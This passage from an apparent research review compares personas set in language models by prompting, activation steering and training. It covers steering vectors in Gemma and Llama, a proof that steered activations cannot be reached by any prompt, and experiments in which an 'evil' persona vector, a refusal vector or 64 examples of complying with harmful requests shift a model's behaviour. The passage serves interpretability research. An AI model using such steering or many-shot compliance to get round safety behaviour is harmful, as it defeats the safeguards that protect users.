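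The vectors may have been too weak to affect Gemma, which is a simpler explanation than the researchers' view that its safety mechanisms resist steering. The average rate under steering was 10.8 per cent, almost the same as the 10.7 per cent with a neutral prompt. The researchers used vectors of length 1 and the same strength in every model, whereas Maiya and colleagues needed a constant hundreds of times larger in a smaller Gemma 3 model than in Llama. The two groups' methods differ, but this is still a good reason to measure the personas' traits in Gemma before concluding anything about its safety.

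### Can a prompt produce the same internal state?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives a more general argument that steering and prompting differ. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, and each produces one activation at a given layer and token, so these activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of them will almost certainly give an activation that no prompt of that length produces. The proof relies on standard assumptions about how developers initialise and train a model, and it also covers steering vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another.

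They also tried to find matching prompts in three models of at most about 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm compares a given activation with those that every possible token would produce, picks the match, and moves to the next position. It recovered prompts from ordinary activations, but it failed at the first token every time when the activations were steered by an "evil" persona vector or a refusal vector. The nearest available prompt was usually the original one, which produced an ordinary answer.

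The proof doesn't establish that a steered persona is a different kind of persona from a prompted one, because it concerns only exact matches between activations. It would apply equally to a vector too small to change a single word. Two different prompts that both make a model sarcastic also produce different activations. For identity, it matters more whether a prompt can come close enough to produce the same behaviour, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

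In one experiment, they gave Llama 3.2 1B up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. With more examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from those of the steered model. The prompt and the steering vector evidently produced similar behaviour in different ways, although the experiment tested compliance rather than a persona.

Bigelow and colleagues, whose formula predicted the combined effect of steering and examples, propose a closer relationship between the two. In their account, steering changes the probability the model initially assigns to a persona, and the examples then provide evidence for or against that persona. Both findings can be true, because a vector and a set of examples may change one answer by the same amount while differing in their effects on the model's internals and on its other behavior.

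### How durable is an identity set by instructions?

A prompted identity lasts only as long as the model gives the prompt more weight than what comes later. Maiya and colleagues' results suggest that small models often drop such an identity quickly, at least when a user tells them to stop. A model that drops a persona when asked may still keep it through hours of ordinary conversation, so whether a persona survives a direct challenge and whether it lasts over time need separate tests.

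A steered persona can't substitute for either test, because the person running the code decides how long it lasts and when to replace it. When Liu and colleagues switched models to a new style partway through a conversation, steering changed the style more fully than their prompt-based method did in both models they tested. This is useful for control, but a persona that someone can replace between two messages is poor evidence of a lasting identity.

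Training gives the best evidence that an identity can outlast the instructions that first defined it. In Maiya and colleagues' experiment, the larger model was given the constitution as a prompt, and the small models still showed the character at test time without the constitution in their prompts. The results over 60 turns suggest that how long such a character lasts depends on the training method.

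A fairer comparison would start with prompted, steered and trained models that show a persona equally strongly. Halfway through a conversation, the researcher would remove the prompt or the vector and clear the model's stored activations, leaving only the text. The control would be a model given the same text but not trained on the persona. Any persona it showed would come from imitating the earlier replies, and only what the trained model showed beyond that would count as evidence of a durable identity.
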